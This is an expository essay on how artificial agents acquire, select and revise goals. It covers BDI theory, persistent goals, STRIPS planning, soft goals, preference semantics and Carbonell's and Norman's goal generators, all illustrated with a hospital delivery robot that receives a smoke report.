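# Where an agent's goals come from and how they change

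## What a goal is and what it means to ask where it comes from

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them. A goal is a state of affairs that the agent represents and has chosen to bring about or maintain. Most planning programs receive their goals as part of the problem and work out only how to reach them. Researchers in philosophy, psychology, logic and computer science also study agents that form their own goals and change them when the world or their beliefs change.

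Suppose a pharmacist tells a hospital robot to take a parcel to Ward 6. The robot has a map, a battery gauge and a program that finds routes. Halfway down a corridor, it receives a message that a sensor near the linen store has detected smoke. Nobody tells the robot what to do. A human porter would very likely stop and raise the alarm. What would the robot need inside it for "raise the alarm" to become its goal too?

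The message alone would not give the robot the goal of raising the alarm. The robot could store "smoke near the linen store" beside its map without acting on it. It would also need a standing concern that smoke bears on, such as keeping patients from harm, and enough knowledge to connect the two, namely that smoke usually means fire, fire endangers patients, and an alarm gets people out. Because it is already delivering a parcel, it would also need a way to decide which task comes first. A designer could avoid most of this with a single rule, "on a smoke report, raise the alarm". The goal would then come from the rule, and the explanation would be short. But the same robot would do nothing about a gas leak or a patient lying on the floor unless the designer had foreseen those too.

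### Beliefs, desires, goals and intentions

The robot's beliefs are the information it treats as true, and they may be wrong. For example, the "smoke" may be steam from the laundry. A desire is a state of affairs the agent would like. Desires can conflict, and some are impossible to satisfy. The robot might desire both to be at Ward 6 within two minutes and to be at the alarm point at the other end of the building. A goal is a state the agent has selected. An intention is a goal the agent has committed to, together with an action or plan for achieving it, such as taking the east lift to the ward.

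"The parcel is in Ward 6" is a top-level goal because the robot does not hold it merely as a means to another of its goals. "I am in the lift" is a subgoal because the robot adopts it only to reach the ward. Whether "raise the alarm" is a top-level goal or a subgoal depends on the design. If the robot already has the goal of keeping patients safe, raising the alarm is a means to that goal and so a subgoal. If patient safety is only a desire that stays inactive until smoke appears, the report of smoke produces a new top-level goal, "these patients are out of danger", with raising the alarm as a subgoal. Under the designer's single rule, raising the alarm is itself a top-level goal.

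Keeping patients safe is also a different kind of goal from delivering a parcel. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) distinguishes achievement goals, which aim to reach a state that typically does not hold yet, from maintenance goals, which aim to preserve a state. Some maintenance goals are reactive, meaning that the agent waits until something goes wrong and then fixes it.

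Using this vocabulary doesn't commit anyone to the view that robots have minds. In *Eva*, Cohen and Galescu (2023) describe a dialogue system that reasons explicitly with beliefs, goals and intentions to help people with tasks such as booking a vaccination. They take no position on whether the system really has intentions, and claim only that it behaves as though it does.

Authors draw the line between desire and goal in different places. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) treat goals as desires that the agent has chosen, that are consistent with one another, and that the agent believes it can achieve. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) replaced goals with desires, and remarked that desires, unlike goals, may be numerous and incompatible. Yet the logic in that paper requires an agent's desires to be consistent. Hobbs and Gordon, in *Goals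 in a Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology*, aim to describe how people ordinarily think about minds, and they let goals conflict. For example, a student can study for an exam and then go out drinking the whole night before it, pursuing two incompatible goals. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues define a goal as a representation of courses of events that the agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about.

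*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) treats goals as choices among the ways the world might be, as far as the agent can tell. Anything the agent believes holds in all of these possible worlds, including the chosen ones, so under this definition it oddly counts as a goal too. Rao and Georgeff built their 1991 logic partly to avoid such results. In their example, a dental patient who believes that pain always accompanies a filling can still have the goal of a filling without having pain as a goal.

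The definition of "goal" affects what counts as explaining where a goal came from. If goals are by definition desires that an agent has chosen, then saying that the agent chose a goal from among its desires is a complete explanation, but it leaves open where those desires came from.

### Four questions about one goal

Asking where a goal comes from can mean asking at least four questions, and a theory may answer one of them well without addressing the others.

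Goal generation is the process that produces a candidate goal the agent did not have before. In the corridor, it is whatever makes "raise the alarm" an option for a robot that a moment ago was concerned only with lifts and doors. Goal selection is choosing which candidates to pursue. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, list reasons why an agent cannot just act on whatever it desires: its desires may contradict each other (to marry Ann and to marry Beth), some may be beyond reach, the world changes, and no agent has the resources to replan constantly. The robot has to choose even if both of its candidates are sensible.

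Goal revision covers what happens to an agent's set of goals after something changes. The robot might suspend the delivery, raise the alarm, and resume the delivery an hour later, or it might permanently lower the delivery's priority. Dropping a goal is a kind of revision, but it needs separate treatment because the best-known formal rule about goals covers dropping and little else. The question about dropping is what would entitle the robot to stop trying to raise the alarm. It could presumably stop if the bell were already ringing, but a low battery might not be a good enough reason.

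Goal generation and goal selection are easy to confuse because agent programs often combine them. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues distilled a common scheme from existing programming frameworks. An agent adopts a goal, which is suspended at first, then activates it, generates a plan and executes the plan. The agent may suspend the goal again if something more important turns up, and it eventually drops the goal. The scheme uses "adopts" to cover both generation and selection, and specifies only that the agent adopts goals for some reason, such as a request from its owner or another agent. Some of the frameworks they reviewed have no mechanism for adopting goals, so the programmer supplies a set of goals at start-up and the agent only pursues them.

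Identifying what prompted a change of goal also leaves part of the change unexplained. In *Goal Formation through Interaction in the Situation Calculus*, De Giacomo and Lespérance give two common reasons for an agent to revise its goals: its circumstances change, or someone gives it an order. The smoke report is an example of the first, and the pharmacist's instruction is an example of the second. In both cases, one still has to explain why this agent acquired that goal when it received the message, when a vending machine on the same network would not have.

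### Why deriving subgoals is not enough

There is one kind of goal whose origin is well understood. Hobbs and Gordon state it as an axiom, which they build up in steps. They begin with the simplest version: if an agent has the goal *e*₂, and *e*₁ causes *e*₂, then the agent also has the goal *e*₁. This needs a correction at once, because agents act on the causal connections they believe in, which may not be real. So the condition becomes that the agent *believes* that *e*₁ causes *e*₂. A further correction allows for the fact that there are usually several ways to bring something about, and the agent need not want all of them. The result holds only by default:

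goal(*a*, *e*₂) and believes(*a*, *e*₁ causes *e*₂) → normally, goal(*a*, *e*₁), as a subgoal of *e*₂

Someone who wants the light on and believes that flipping the switch turns it on comes to want to flip the switch. Likewise, a robot that wants to be on the third floor comes to want to be in the lift.

In this account, beliefs help determine which subgoals an agent derives. If the robot learns that the lift is out of order, it will derive a different subgoal, perhaps using the ramp, without any change in what it ultimately wants. But the axiom has a goal on its left-hand side, so it can only derive goals from other goals. For example, the robot wants the alarm to ring because it wants people to leave the building, and it wants that because it wants the patients unharmed. This chain either stops at a goal that is not a means to any other, runs on forever, or goes in a circle. If it stops,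 the axiom doesn't explain where that final goal came from.

Hobbs and Gordon assume that every agent has exactly one top-level goal, which they call "Thriving", and that it derives all its other goals by planning from its beliefs about what will make it thrive. They assume this mainly so that they can stop worrying about "the mysterious process by which an agent comes to have goals" and treat everything as a planning problem. They don't define thriving, because people and cultures differ so much over what it is. On their account, a soldier who dies for a country and an ascetic who chooses a life of pain are both trying to thrive but have different beliefs about how to do it.

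This is hard to fault as a formal convenience, and it may even be literally true of a robot whose designer writes "the hospital runs well" as the top-level goal and leaves the planner to work out the subgoals. The planner would then derive the alarm as a subgoal from the smoke report. But this makes the top-level goal nearly empty. All the differences between agents now lie in their beliefs about what thriving requires, and the theory does not explain how they acquired those beliefs.

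A top-level goal can also arise while a system is running, as it does in Eva. When Eva infers what a user is trying to do, it adopts that goal as its own unless the goal conflicts with its other goals and obligations. Eva's goal of making an appointment, for example, then depends on the user's goal and need not be a means to any other goal of Eva's. This is a modest rule for generating goals. Unlike subgoal derivation, it does not require the agent to already have a parent goal for the new one. The rule does not change Eva's disposition to help, which the designers built in.

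### The BDI model and the rule of commitment

Much of the research on agents with goals uses the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, inspired by the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions play a part in practical reasoning that beliefs and desires do not. In Rao and Georgeff's 1995 version, beliefs carry information about the likely state of the world, desires carry the agent's objectives and their priorities, and intentions record its currently chosen course of action. Rao and Georgeff illustrate the need for intentions with an air traffic management system that was on trial at Sydney airport. The wind may change while an aircraft is approaching, or while the system is still calculating the landing order. Rethinking everything at each step would leave the system too little time to act, but if it never reconsidered, it would carry out plans that no longer work. Storing intentions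 lets it keep to its decisions and reconsider them only after a significant change. The model includes desires but doesn't explain where they come from. Rao and Georgeff treat objectives as an input to the agent's choice, and add that the agent has no direct control over its desires.

Rao and Georgeff describe agents that differ in how firmly they hold to their decisions. A blindly committed agent refuses any change in its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments. A single-minded agent lets changes in its beliefs overturn its commitments, and an open-minded agent lets changes in either its beliefs or its desires overturn them.

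Cohen and Levesque had proposed a more exact rule in 1990: keep a goal until you believe that you have achieved it, or believe that it is impossible, or the reason for it is gone. They called a goal that an agent holds in this way a persistent goal. Cohen and Galescu restate the definition for an agent *X*, a state *P* and a reason *Q*. With B short for "*X* believes that" and G for "*X* has the goal that", *P* is a persistent goal relative to *Q* when:

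G◊*P* ∧ ¬B*P* ∧ [ (B*P* ∨ B□¬*P* ∨ ¬B*Q*) before ¬G◊*P* ]

The diamond means "eventually" and the box means "always". *X* has chosen that *P* should come true at some time, and does not believe that *P* is true now. *X* gives up that choice only after coming to believe *P*, coming to believe that *P* will never be true, or no longer believing *Q*. An intention to act is then a persistent goal of having done the action.

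The rule includes *Q* because it would be too rigid without it. Cohen and Levesque call an agent fanatical if it can drop a goal only on success or impossibility. Suppose a nurse from Ward 6 meets the robot in the corridor and takes the parcel. The robot is not yet in the lift, and the lift works, so a fanatical robot would keep trying to get into it. If the goal of being in the lift is relative to the goal of delivering the parcel, the robot can drop both. Eva handles its users' changes of mind in the same way. If a user no longer wants the appointment, Eva can abandon its own goal of making the appointment, together with the parts of the plan that depended on that goal.

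The 1990 version lets the agent drop a goal on that ground only if it believes *Q* is false, while the Eva version requires only that it no longer believes *Q*. Suppose the robot wants to raise the alarm because there is smoke, but then its sensor fails and it has no belief about the smoke either way. The Eva version lets it drop the goal. The 1990 version requires it to keep the goal, which is probably the better policy in a hospital.

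Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, recounts Munindar Singh's objection to persistence as a theory of goals. Cohen and Levesque proved that under certain conditions a persistent goal eventually comes true. They assume that no agent pursues a goal forever, so the agent eventually drops it. By the definition (here in its fanatical form, without *Q*), it must first believe the goal achieved or impossible. If it never believes the goal impossible, it must believe it achieved, and if its beliefs on the matter are always correct, the goal has come about. Singh's counterexample was a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should stand on top of Mount Everest. Under these conditions Kohl gets there, even if nobody has tried to bring it about and he knows nothing of the goal. The definition limits when an agent can drop a goal, but something else has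 to account for the agent's effort to achieve it.

The opening clause of the definition assumes that the agent has already chosen the goal *P*, and Cohen and Levesque describe their project as making explicit the conditions under which an agent can drop its goals. Under this rule, the robot in the corridor must keep its goal of delivering the parcel, though it may put the delivery off, because the smoke report does not mean that the parcel has been delivered, make delivery impossible, or remove the pharmacist's reason for sending it. A robot that rolls past the linen store without ever considering the alarm also complies fully with the rule.

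## STRIPS and classical planning: the goal as an input

Like the commitment rule, most planning programs start from a goal the agent has already chosen. Their usual way of stating a problem goes back to STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, which Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971. The program made plans for Shakey, a mobile robot that pushed boxes around a set of rooms (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993). Classical planning, the field that grew up around this work, is the search for a sequence of actions that leads from a known starting state to a state satisfying a given goal.

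### The delivery as a planning problem

Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, write a planning problem as ⟨*F*, *I*, *O*, *G*⟩. *F* is the set of facts that can be true or false, *I* contains the facts that are true at the start, *O* is the set of actions, and *G* contains the facts that must be true at the end. Each action *a* has preconditions Pre(*a*), a list Add(*a*) of facts it makes true, and a list Del(*a*) of facts it makes false. The robot can carry out *a* in a state *s* if *s* contains everything in Pre(*a*), and the next state is then

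*s*′ = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*)

Any fact on neither list stays as it was. A plan is a sequence of actions that the robot can carry out starting from *I* and that ends in a state containing all of *G*. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions.

For the hospital robot, *I* contains "robot in pharmacy", "parcel in pharmacy" and "lift working", and *G* contains only "parcel in Ward 6". A designer might describe the actions like this:

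| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | robot in pharmacy, parcel in pharmacy | parcel on robot | parcel in pharmacy | 1 |
| Leave pharmacy | robot in pharmacy | robot in corridor | robot in pharmacy | 1 |
| Take lift | robot in corridor, lift working | robot in Ward 6 | robot in corridor | 1 |
| Take ramp | robot in corridor | robot in Ward 6 | robot in corridor | 4 |
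| Unload | robot in Ward 6, parcel on robot | parcel in Ward 6 | parcel on robot | 1 |
| Ring alarm | robot in corridor | alarm ringing | nothing | 1 |

STRIPS finds plans by means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal, looks for an action that would reduce the difference, and makes that action's preconditions its next subgoals. Here "parcel in Ward 6" is false at the start, and only unloading makes it true. Unloading requires the parcel to be on the robot and the robot to be in Ward 6. Loading achieves the first, and its preconditions already hold, so the planner applies it. Taking the lift achieves the second, but the robot has to be in the corridor to take it, so the planner first applies "leave pharmacy". The complete plan is to load, leave the pharmacy, take the lift and unload, at a cost of 4.

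The order in which the planner works on the subgoals matters. If it had started with the robot's position, it would have sent the robot upstairs without the parcel. No action in the table leads back to the pharmacy, so the planner would have had to abandon that line of search and try the other order.

In one of Fikes and Nilsson's tests, the robot had to go from one room through a corridor to a marked point in another room. STRIPS found a five-step plan in 123 seconds of computing time, and spent about 105 of those seconds proving which facts held in which state.

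Every intermediate state in such a plan is a subgoal of the kind Hobbs and Gordon's axiom describes. *I* contains the robot's beliefs about what is true now, and the action descriptions contain its beliefs about what causes what.

### What the smoke report does to the plan

The robot is in the corridor with the parcel on board when the smoke message arrives. Suppose the program adds "smoke near the linen store" to the current state and plans again from scratch. No action has smoke as a precondition or effect, so the robot can carry out the same sequences of actions as before, at the same cost, and each ends in the same state as before with the smoke added. *G* doesn't mention smoke, so the same sequences count as plans. The lowest-cost plan is still to take the lift and unload. The robot could ring the alarm, but that would add 1 to the cost without helping to deliver the parcel.

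Shakey's software would not even have replanned. Fikes and Nilsson describe an execution monitor that worked out, for each point in a plan, which facts the remaining steps depended on, a set they called the kernel. After each step, the monitor checked whether the goal was already true, then whether the kernel before the last step was true, and so on back through the plan. It called for a new plan only if none of the kernels held. In the corridor, the kernel is "robot in corridor", "lift working" and "parcel on robot". A smoke report changes none of these facts, so the robot carries on. If a nurse carries the parcel up to Ward 6 in the meantime, the goal is already true at the next check and the robot stops.

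The report does matter if it changes what the robot can do. Suppose the fire-control system shuts down the lifts when it detects smoke, and the robot receives this information. "Lift working" is now false, so the planner sends the robot up the ramp. Now suppose a locked door blocks the ramp and opens only when the alarm sounds, so "take ramp" has "alarm ringing" as an extra precondition. The best plan is then to ring the alarm, take the ramp and unload. The robot raises the alarm, as a human porter would, but it does so to deliver a parcel. If someone props the door open, and the planner's description of "take ramp" is updated to remove the extra precondition, the plan no longer includes ringing the alarm, even though the linen store is still on fire.

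Whether smoke affects a plan therefore depends on what the designer wrote into the action descriptions. Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, objects that the human operator then does the reasoning about the consequences of actions and gives the planner the results. Every action has endless consequences. Feeding a cat makes it slightly heavier, but nobody would put that on an add list unless the cat were balancing on a board about to break. Pollock concludes that the operator often cannot choose the right descriptions without first solving the planning problem, which would make the planner unnecessary. But even a robot that could work out that smoke endangers patients would use that knowledge only to deliver the parcel, as long as *G* stayed the same.

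### Why designers keep the goal fixed

The usual standards for judging a planner all refer to a goal. A planner is sound if every plan it returns reaches the goal, complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and optimal if no other plan for the goal has a lower cost than the one it returns. A program free to replace the goal could meet all three standards trivially by adopting "robot in corridor", which is already true, and returning a plan with no actions. When the goal is fixed, the standards are demanding enough to be worth proving theorems about. Pollock's *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* develops a provably sound and complete set of procedures for planning backwards from a goal.

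A fixed goal makes it possible to criticize a plan, as one of Shakey's test problems shows. STRIPS had to plan how to turn on a light switch that was out of the robot's reach. (The real Shakey could not climb boxes or work switches.) In the plan, the robot goes to a box, climbs onto it, climbs off, pushes it to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. Fikes and Nilsson call this solution interesting but non-optimal. The first climb is a waste only because the robot has no goal besides turning on the light.

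A fixed goal also lets a program search for a plan without judging the goal's value. The same program can plan for deliveries, light switches or boxes. Pollock divides practical thinking into adopting goals, constructing plans, adopting plans and carrying them out, and a classical planner only constructs plans. Fixed goals made it possible to compare planners fairly. At the International Planning Competition, research groups run their programs on the same problems, and the results would mean little if each program could choose its own goals.

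The user also benefits. The pharmacist can state the task without knowing how the planner works, and anyone can check the plan by confirming that each action's preconditions hold when it is applied and that the goal is true at the end. Programs called validators do this automatically. When Keyder and Geffner used a family of planners with a bug that could produce invalid plans in one of their test domains, they ran the plans through a validator and found them all valid. A validator could not do this for a planner that revised its goals along the way unless someone also supplied a standard for acceptable revisions.

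As early as 1972, *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving*, by Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, described existing work as concerned with "simple" plans, in which one robot carries out a linear sequence of actions to reach a single goal in a static environment. The paper also discussed ways to relax these limits. Jaime Carbonell later complained that planners left the origin of goals unexplained. Work on goal-driven autonomy extended classical planning to agents that change their goals after unexpected events.

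### Can anyone deliberate about ends?

Philosophers restricted reasoning to means long before planners did. Aristotle wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, "We deliberate not about ends but about means." A doctor takes healing as the end and deliberates only about how to achieve it. According to Pollock, the method of working backwards from a goal dates to Aristotle.

In STRIPS, the user supplies the goal. David Hume held that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and in the view that grew out of this, the passions supply people's ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, reason on this view can find the means to those ends but has no independent standard for judging them. Cammack, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, reads Aristotle as holding that nature supplies people's ends and that they are not in our power.

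The analogy between people and classical planners fails in one respect, because a planner cannot give up its goal. If rationality simply required people to take the means to whatever ends they had, anyone could create a reason for doing something by adopting a pointless end that it served, which many philosophers find implausible. One response, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as widely discussed, is that rationality requires only that means and ends fit together. A person who wants the end but dislikes the means can meet this requirement by either taking the means or giving up the end. A classical planner has only the first option. If the lowest-cost plan for delivering the parcel is appalling in a way the designer did not include in the cost, the planner will still return it.

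Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, replies to the Humean view by describing how an agent can reason about a vague or general end by making it more specific, which is different from finding means to it or deducing conclusions from a rule. Suppose a hospital manager has the end of looking after patients and specifies it as "get medicines to the wards on time, except when someone is in danger". Delivering medicines on time is part of looking after patients, rather than something that causes them to be looked after. The manager could have specified the end differently, and can have reasons for preferring this specification. In Richardson's Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), the best specification is the one that fits best with the agent's other ends, and the method also applies to ends that people value solely for their own sake.

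Cammack objects to using this idea to defend Aristotle, arguing that specifying an end is a form of reflection but not what Aristotle meant by deliberation. That dispute about Aristotle's terms doesn't affect Richardson's main point. Specification can give an agent a goal with new content that is not a means to the old one, which subgoal derivation cannot do. STRIPS has no such operation, and its goals leave little room for one because *G* already lists the exact facts that have to be true. But specification needs an end to start from. Richardson accepts a general form of internalism, the view that an agent's reasons for action must be grounded in motivations it already has. On that view, the manager can work out what looking after patients requires when there is smoke, but someone who didn't care about anything would have no end to specify.

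### Optional goals and the values behind them

Richardson's method tests each end against the others. Planning research has its own way of weighing goals against one another, which looks at first like a way around the fixed goal. The designer gives the planner a list of optional goals, often called soft goals, and the planner decides which of them are worth pursuing. With *u*(*p*) for the value of reaching an optional goal *p*, and *c*(π) for the cost of a plan π, the planner looks for the plan with the highest net benefit:

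*u*(π) = (sum of *u*(*p*) over the optional goals that π reaches) − *c*(π)

Suppose the lift is out of order, so delivering the parcel costs 7, and the delivery is worth 10. The robot could also collect blood samples from the floor below, which is worth 6 and costs 8. Doing both costs only 12, because part of the journey serves both errands. The parcel alone yields a net benefit of 3, the samples alone yield −2, and both together yield 4, so the planner selects both, even though it would not choose to collect the samples alone.

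This is real goal selection, and it can be hard. In an example from *Anytime Heuristic Search for Partial Satisfaction Planning* (Benton, Do and Kambhampati, 2008), a truck carries three packages, and each of four towns could take one. The best plan skips the nearest town, although a delivery there is worth 50 and the drive costs only 40. Benton and colleagues point out that choosing the goals before planning can, in the worst case, be as hard as the whole planning problem, and that the chosen goals may turn out to be impossible to achieve together. But they define each goal's value as its worth to the user, so the planner chooses which towns to serve based on values the user has already set.

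Keyder and Geffner showed that optional goals add nothing to what classical planning can express. They convert each optional goal into a compulsory one that the planner can satisfy in either of two ways once the real actions are over. If the optional goal is true, an action called "collect" settles it at no cost. If it is false, an action called "forgo" settles it at a cost equal to its value. The planner's goal is now to settle every item, and it simply looks for the cheapest plan. For the hospital robot the figures are:

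| Goals reached | Value | Cost of actions | Net benefit | Total cost after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Parcel only | 10 | 7 | 3 | 12 − 5 + 6 = 13 |
| Samples only | 6 | 8 | −2 | 8 + 10 = 18 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

In every row, the total cost equals 16 (the combined value of all the optional goals) minus the net benefit. The plans therefore rank in the same order in both problems, and a planner that appears to choose among its goals is solving a problem equivalent to one with a single fixed goal.

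The conversion also worked well in practice. On 180 problems from the 2008 planning competition, the best ordinary planner solved 78 converted problems, while the winner of the track for optional goals had solved 71 of the originals. Benton and colleagues, though, had found that their own program did better when it handled preferences directly. Keyder and Geffner attributed this partly to uninformative cost estimates in the version that used the conversion, which led it to skip every optional goal.

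Their method also covers penalties and combinations of facts, which comes closest to giving the robot a new goal in the corridor. A designer could set a penalty of 50 for any plan that ends with smoke near the linen store and the alarm silent. Before the smoke report, ringing the alarm would cost 1 and gain nothing. After the report, it saves 50, so the planner includes it for its own sake. The robot's behaviour changes because its beliefs have changed, but the designer had already set the penalty, which amounts to the designer's single rule for smoke reports with a number attached.

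Recent work keeps the same division. *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions* (2026) starts with a complete plan and a budget that may be too small for it, and looks for the part of the plan that fits the budget and keeps as much value as possible. Deciding whether some part reaches a given value is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The values are an input to the problem, and every fact outside the original goal has a value of zero by definition.

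### Goals as summaries of preferences

Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, go a step further back and define goals in terms of preferences. They argue that a goal alone is a poor guide to action. A monkey whose only goal is to have bananas has no basis for choosing between a quick route to good bananas and a slow route to bad ones, and no guidance at all if it cannot get any. They therefore start from an agent's preferences over complete outcomes. A proposition γ is a goal if the agent likes an outcome with γ at least as much as the same outcome without it. With β for everything else about the outcome, and ≽ for "is at least as good as", this means that for every β for which both outcomes are possible:

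(γ, β) ≽ (¬γ, β)

Under this definition, goals can depend on circumstances. In Wellman and Doyle's example, someone prefers wearing a raincoat when out in the rain and prefers not wearing one otherwise. Neither wearing a raincoat nor going without one is then a goal in general. But if we consider only outcomes where the person is out in the rain, wearing a raincoat is a goal.

The fire alarm works the same way. If the robot prefers a ringing alarm when there is smoke and a silent one when there isn't, learning that there is smoke makes "alarm ringing" a goal. This explains more than STRIPS can, because a new belief and an existing preference together produce a new goal. But the explanation depends on that preference, and Wellman and Doyle take preferences as given.

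Wellman and Doyle also show how much information is lost when preferences are summarized as goals. From goals alone, one can conclude that one outcome is at least as good as another only if it satisfies every goal the other satisfies and the two are alike in all other respects. If the robot can either deliver the parcel or ring the alarm but not both, its two goals do not determine which it should do. Wellman and Doyle still see practical advantages in goals, because goals narrow the search and give the planner a simple test for when to stop, whereas computing the best outcome from a full set of preferences can take a great deal of computation. They do not discuss the role of goals as commitments, and refer readers to Cohen and Levesque for that.

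Reward functions extend the same approach to every situation the agent might be in. In a Markov decision process, the designer specifies the possible states, the actions, the chances of moving from one state to another, and a number for how good each result is. The solution is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. A policy for the hospital could assign "ring alarm" to every state with smoke and a silent alarm, so the robot would respond at once without planning again. Benton and colleagues show how to turn a problem with optional goals into such a process, where the reward for a final state is the total value of the goals it achieves. They found that solving it this way was often too slow. The rewards are again the user's values. If the designer gives no reward for a safe building and no penalty for a silent alarm, a robot following the best policy ignores the smoke in every state.

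In all these methods, new beliefs can change which goals are worth pursuing but cannot change the values. By contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a popular version of the view that rational agents maximise the satisfaction of their desires counts only the desires the agent would still have if it knew the relevant facts. Suppose the delivery is worth 10 to the pharmacist only because the pharmacist believes that a certain patient is in Ward 6, and that patient has moved to another hospital. On this version, the 10 no longer counts. A classical planner cannot make this correction, because it stores only the number, not a reason for it like the *Q* in Cohen and Levesque's rule.

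## Agents with drives and motives: Carbonell's catalogue and the systems that followed

Classical planners cannot act until someone gives them goals or values. In *Where Do Goals Come From*, Jaime Carbonell (1982), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that an AI program is given a goal, usually by its programmer, does nothing but search for a plan, and then goes back to idling whether or not it finds one. He thought that no complete model of the mind could work like this, because intelligent beings have motives of their own and respond to unexpected events. A program stacking blocks would keep stacking them even if a threat appeared.

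Carbonell proposed adding a goal generator that runs in the background while the agent plans and acts. It would monitor the surroundings and the agent's internal state for hunger, tiredness or approaching danger. When it detected one of these, it would interrupt the agent's "rational" processor, which could create a new goal, change the priorities of existing goals, or ignore the interruption. In the hospital corridor, the generator would pick up the smoke message and make the robot at least consider raising the alarm. Carbonell recognized that an agent that allows interruptions has to decide what deserves its attention, a problem that a planner with a fixed goal doesn't have because it attends only to that goal.

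### Five kinds of goal generator

A background monitor must be able to identify which events matter to the agent. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who studied how people and programs understand stories, had proposed that "themes" generate goals. The love theme, for example, generates the goal of protecting loved ones. Carbonell objected that a theme was virtually a black box. Schank and Abelson had not described computationally how themes work or how people acquire them, and had not tried to cover the full range of goal generators.

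Carbonell first listed six broad sources of goals: changes in the body, in a person's mental state, in knowledge and in the outside world, demands from society, and service to other goals. Almost any human goal fits somewhere on this list, but he admitted that the list was "of very little use in developing a process model". It left out the details of how goals arise, and goals in the same category might come from quite different mechanisms. He therefore drew up a more detailed catalogue, grouping goals by the processes that produce them:

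| Class | What produces the goal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Planning for other goals | Locating food in order to eat; seeking a steady income because many goals require money |
| Internal drives | Bodily needs, or changes in the surroundings | Eating when hungry; seeking warmth when the temperature drops |
| Social | Living among other people, or learning from them | Wanting something because someone else has it; obeying the law |
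| Enjoyment | The prospect of pleasure | Getting into a hot tub; collecting stamps for their own sake |
| Mentally derived | Deliberate reasoning | Seeking safety after working out that a grizzly bear may have disturbed the campsite; choosing a career |

The instrumental class includes more than the subgoals that STRIPS derives. Someone with two conflicting goals acquires the goal of resolving the conflict, and someone with a rival may acquire the goal of misleading the rival. Grouping goals by process also separates some that look alike. A person in a hot tub and a person sheltering from freezing weather both want to be warm, but the first is seeking pleasure and the second is responding to a drive.

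In the campsite example, a belief activates a goal without the camper first having a parent goal to plan for. The camper has a standing drive for self-preservation, and the inference about the bear brings it into play. A standing concern for patients would do the same work in the hospital robot. (Carbonell lists the protection of others in one's group among the social goals.)

But the catalogue does not specify how strong the evidence of a bear has to be, what the camper should do about a half-cooked dinner, or when the goal lapses. Carbonell also allowed modellers to treat the mechanism behind basic drives as a black box, although he had criticized Schank and Abelson for leaving one in their theory. He offered the catalogue as a first step, and intended later to model an agent that acquires its own goals and lets them interrupt what it is doing.

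### How a motivation triggers a goal

Norman (1997), in *Motivation-based direction of planning attention in agents with goal autonomy*, noted that Carbonell and others had proposed types of goals and goal generators without a concrete mechanism. Norman's agent runs a simulated warehouse and has motives such as keeping the warehouse stocked, preparing customers' orders and keeping its battery charged. Each motive is a function that takes the agent's current beliefs and returns a list of goals, which may be empty. For example, if the agent comes to believe that some widgets are in a room warmer than 5°C, the stock motive returns the goal of moving them somewhere cooler. The agent deletes each goal after achieving it, but the motive remains and can generate more. In Norman's terms, hunger is a motive that produces a separate goal of relieving it each time it arises.

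An agent with several motives can soon have more goals than it can plan for. Norman therefore gives each goal a strength that depends on its importance and on the time. Let *i* be the goal's importance, *t*₀ the time before which there is no point in acting on it, and *t*₁ the latest time at which the agent can start and still expect to meet the deadline. The strength is zero before *t*₀ and stays at *i* after *t*₁. In between, it rises in a straight line:

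*f*(*t*) = *i* × (*t* − *t*₀) / (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

A goal triggers when its strength exceeds a threshold, which rises when the agent is busy and falls when it has less to do. The agent then checks whether the reasons for the goal still hold, and can pass the goal to the planner, delete it, or put it off. If the agent puts it off, the goal's strength drops to zero and starts to climb again.

Norman simulated a day in the warehouse. One order has an importance of 10. The agent has no reason to start it before 9 am, so *t*₀ is 9 am. The order is due at 5 pm and should take an hour to prepare, so *t*₁ is 4 pm. At noon, the goal's strength is 10 × 3/7, or about 4.3, which is below the threshold of 6.5. By 1 pm, the strength has risen to 5.7 and the agent has finished several jobs, which has lowered the threshold to 5.5, so the goal triggers. The agent puts it off. The strength climbs back to 5.7 by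 3 pm, and this time the agent passes the goal to the planner.

Meanwhile, the agent has found a fault in one of the freezer rooms. At 2 pm, it gains the goal of saving the stock there, with an importance of 12 and a deadline of 2:40. By 2:05, that goal has a strength of 6 and triggers. The goal of tidying another room, which has an importance of only 5, reaches full strength at 2 pm but has to wait until 8 pm, when the threshold falls to 5.

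The hospital robot could treat the smoke report like the freezer fault. If raising the alarm had high importance and a deadline of about a minute, it would trigger almost at once. But its strength can never exceed its importance, so the designer would have to set that importance above the highest threshold a busy robot might reach. Otherwise, the robot could fail to raise the alarm when it had too many parcels to deliver.

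The warehouse agent can sense a room's temperature only when it is in the room, so it found the freezer fault only because it went to look. After each check, a curiosity motive generates a goal to check the temperature again, with a deadline four hours later. Carbonell's catalogue includes recurring goals, but only those that come from bodily needs. Norman adds goals that recur after a set period or follow a timetable. For example, a customer might collect the same order every Friday at 10 am. If the agent finishes one order half an hour late, setting the next deadline a week after completion would move it to 10:30, but a timetable would keep it at 10.

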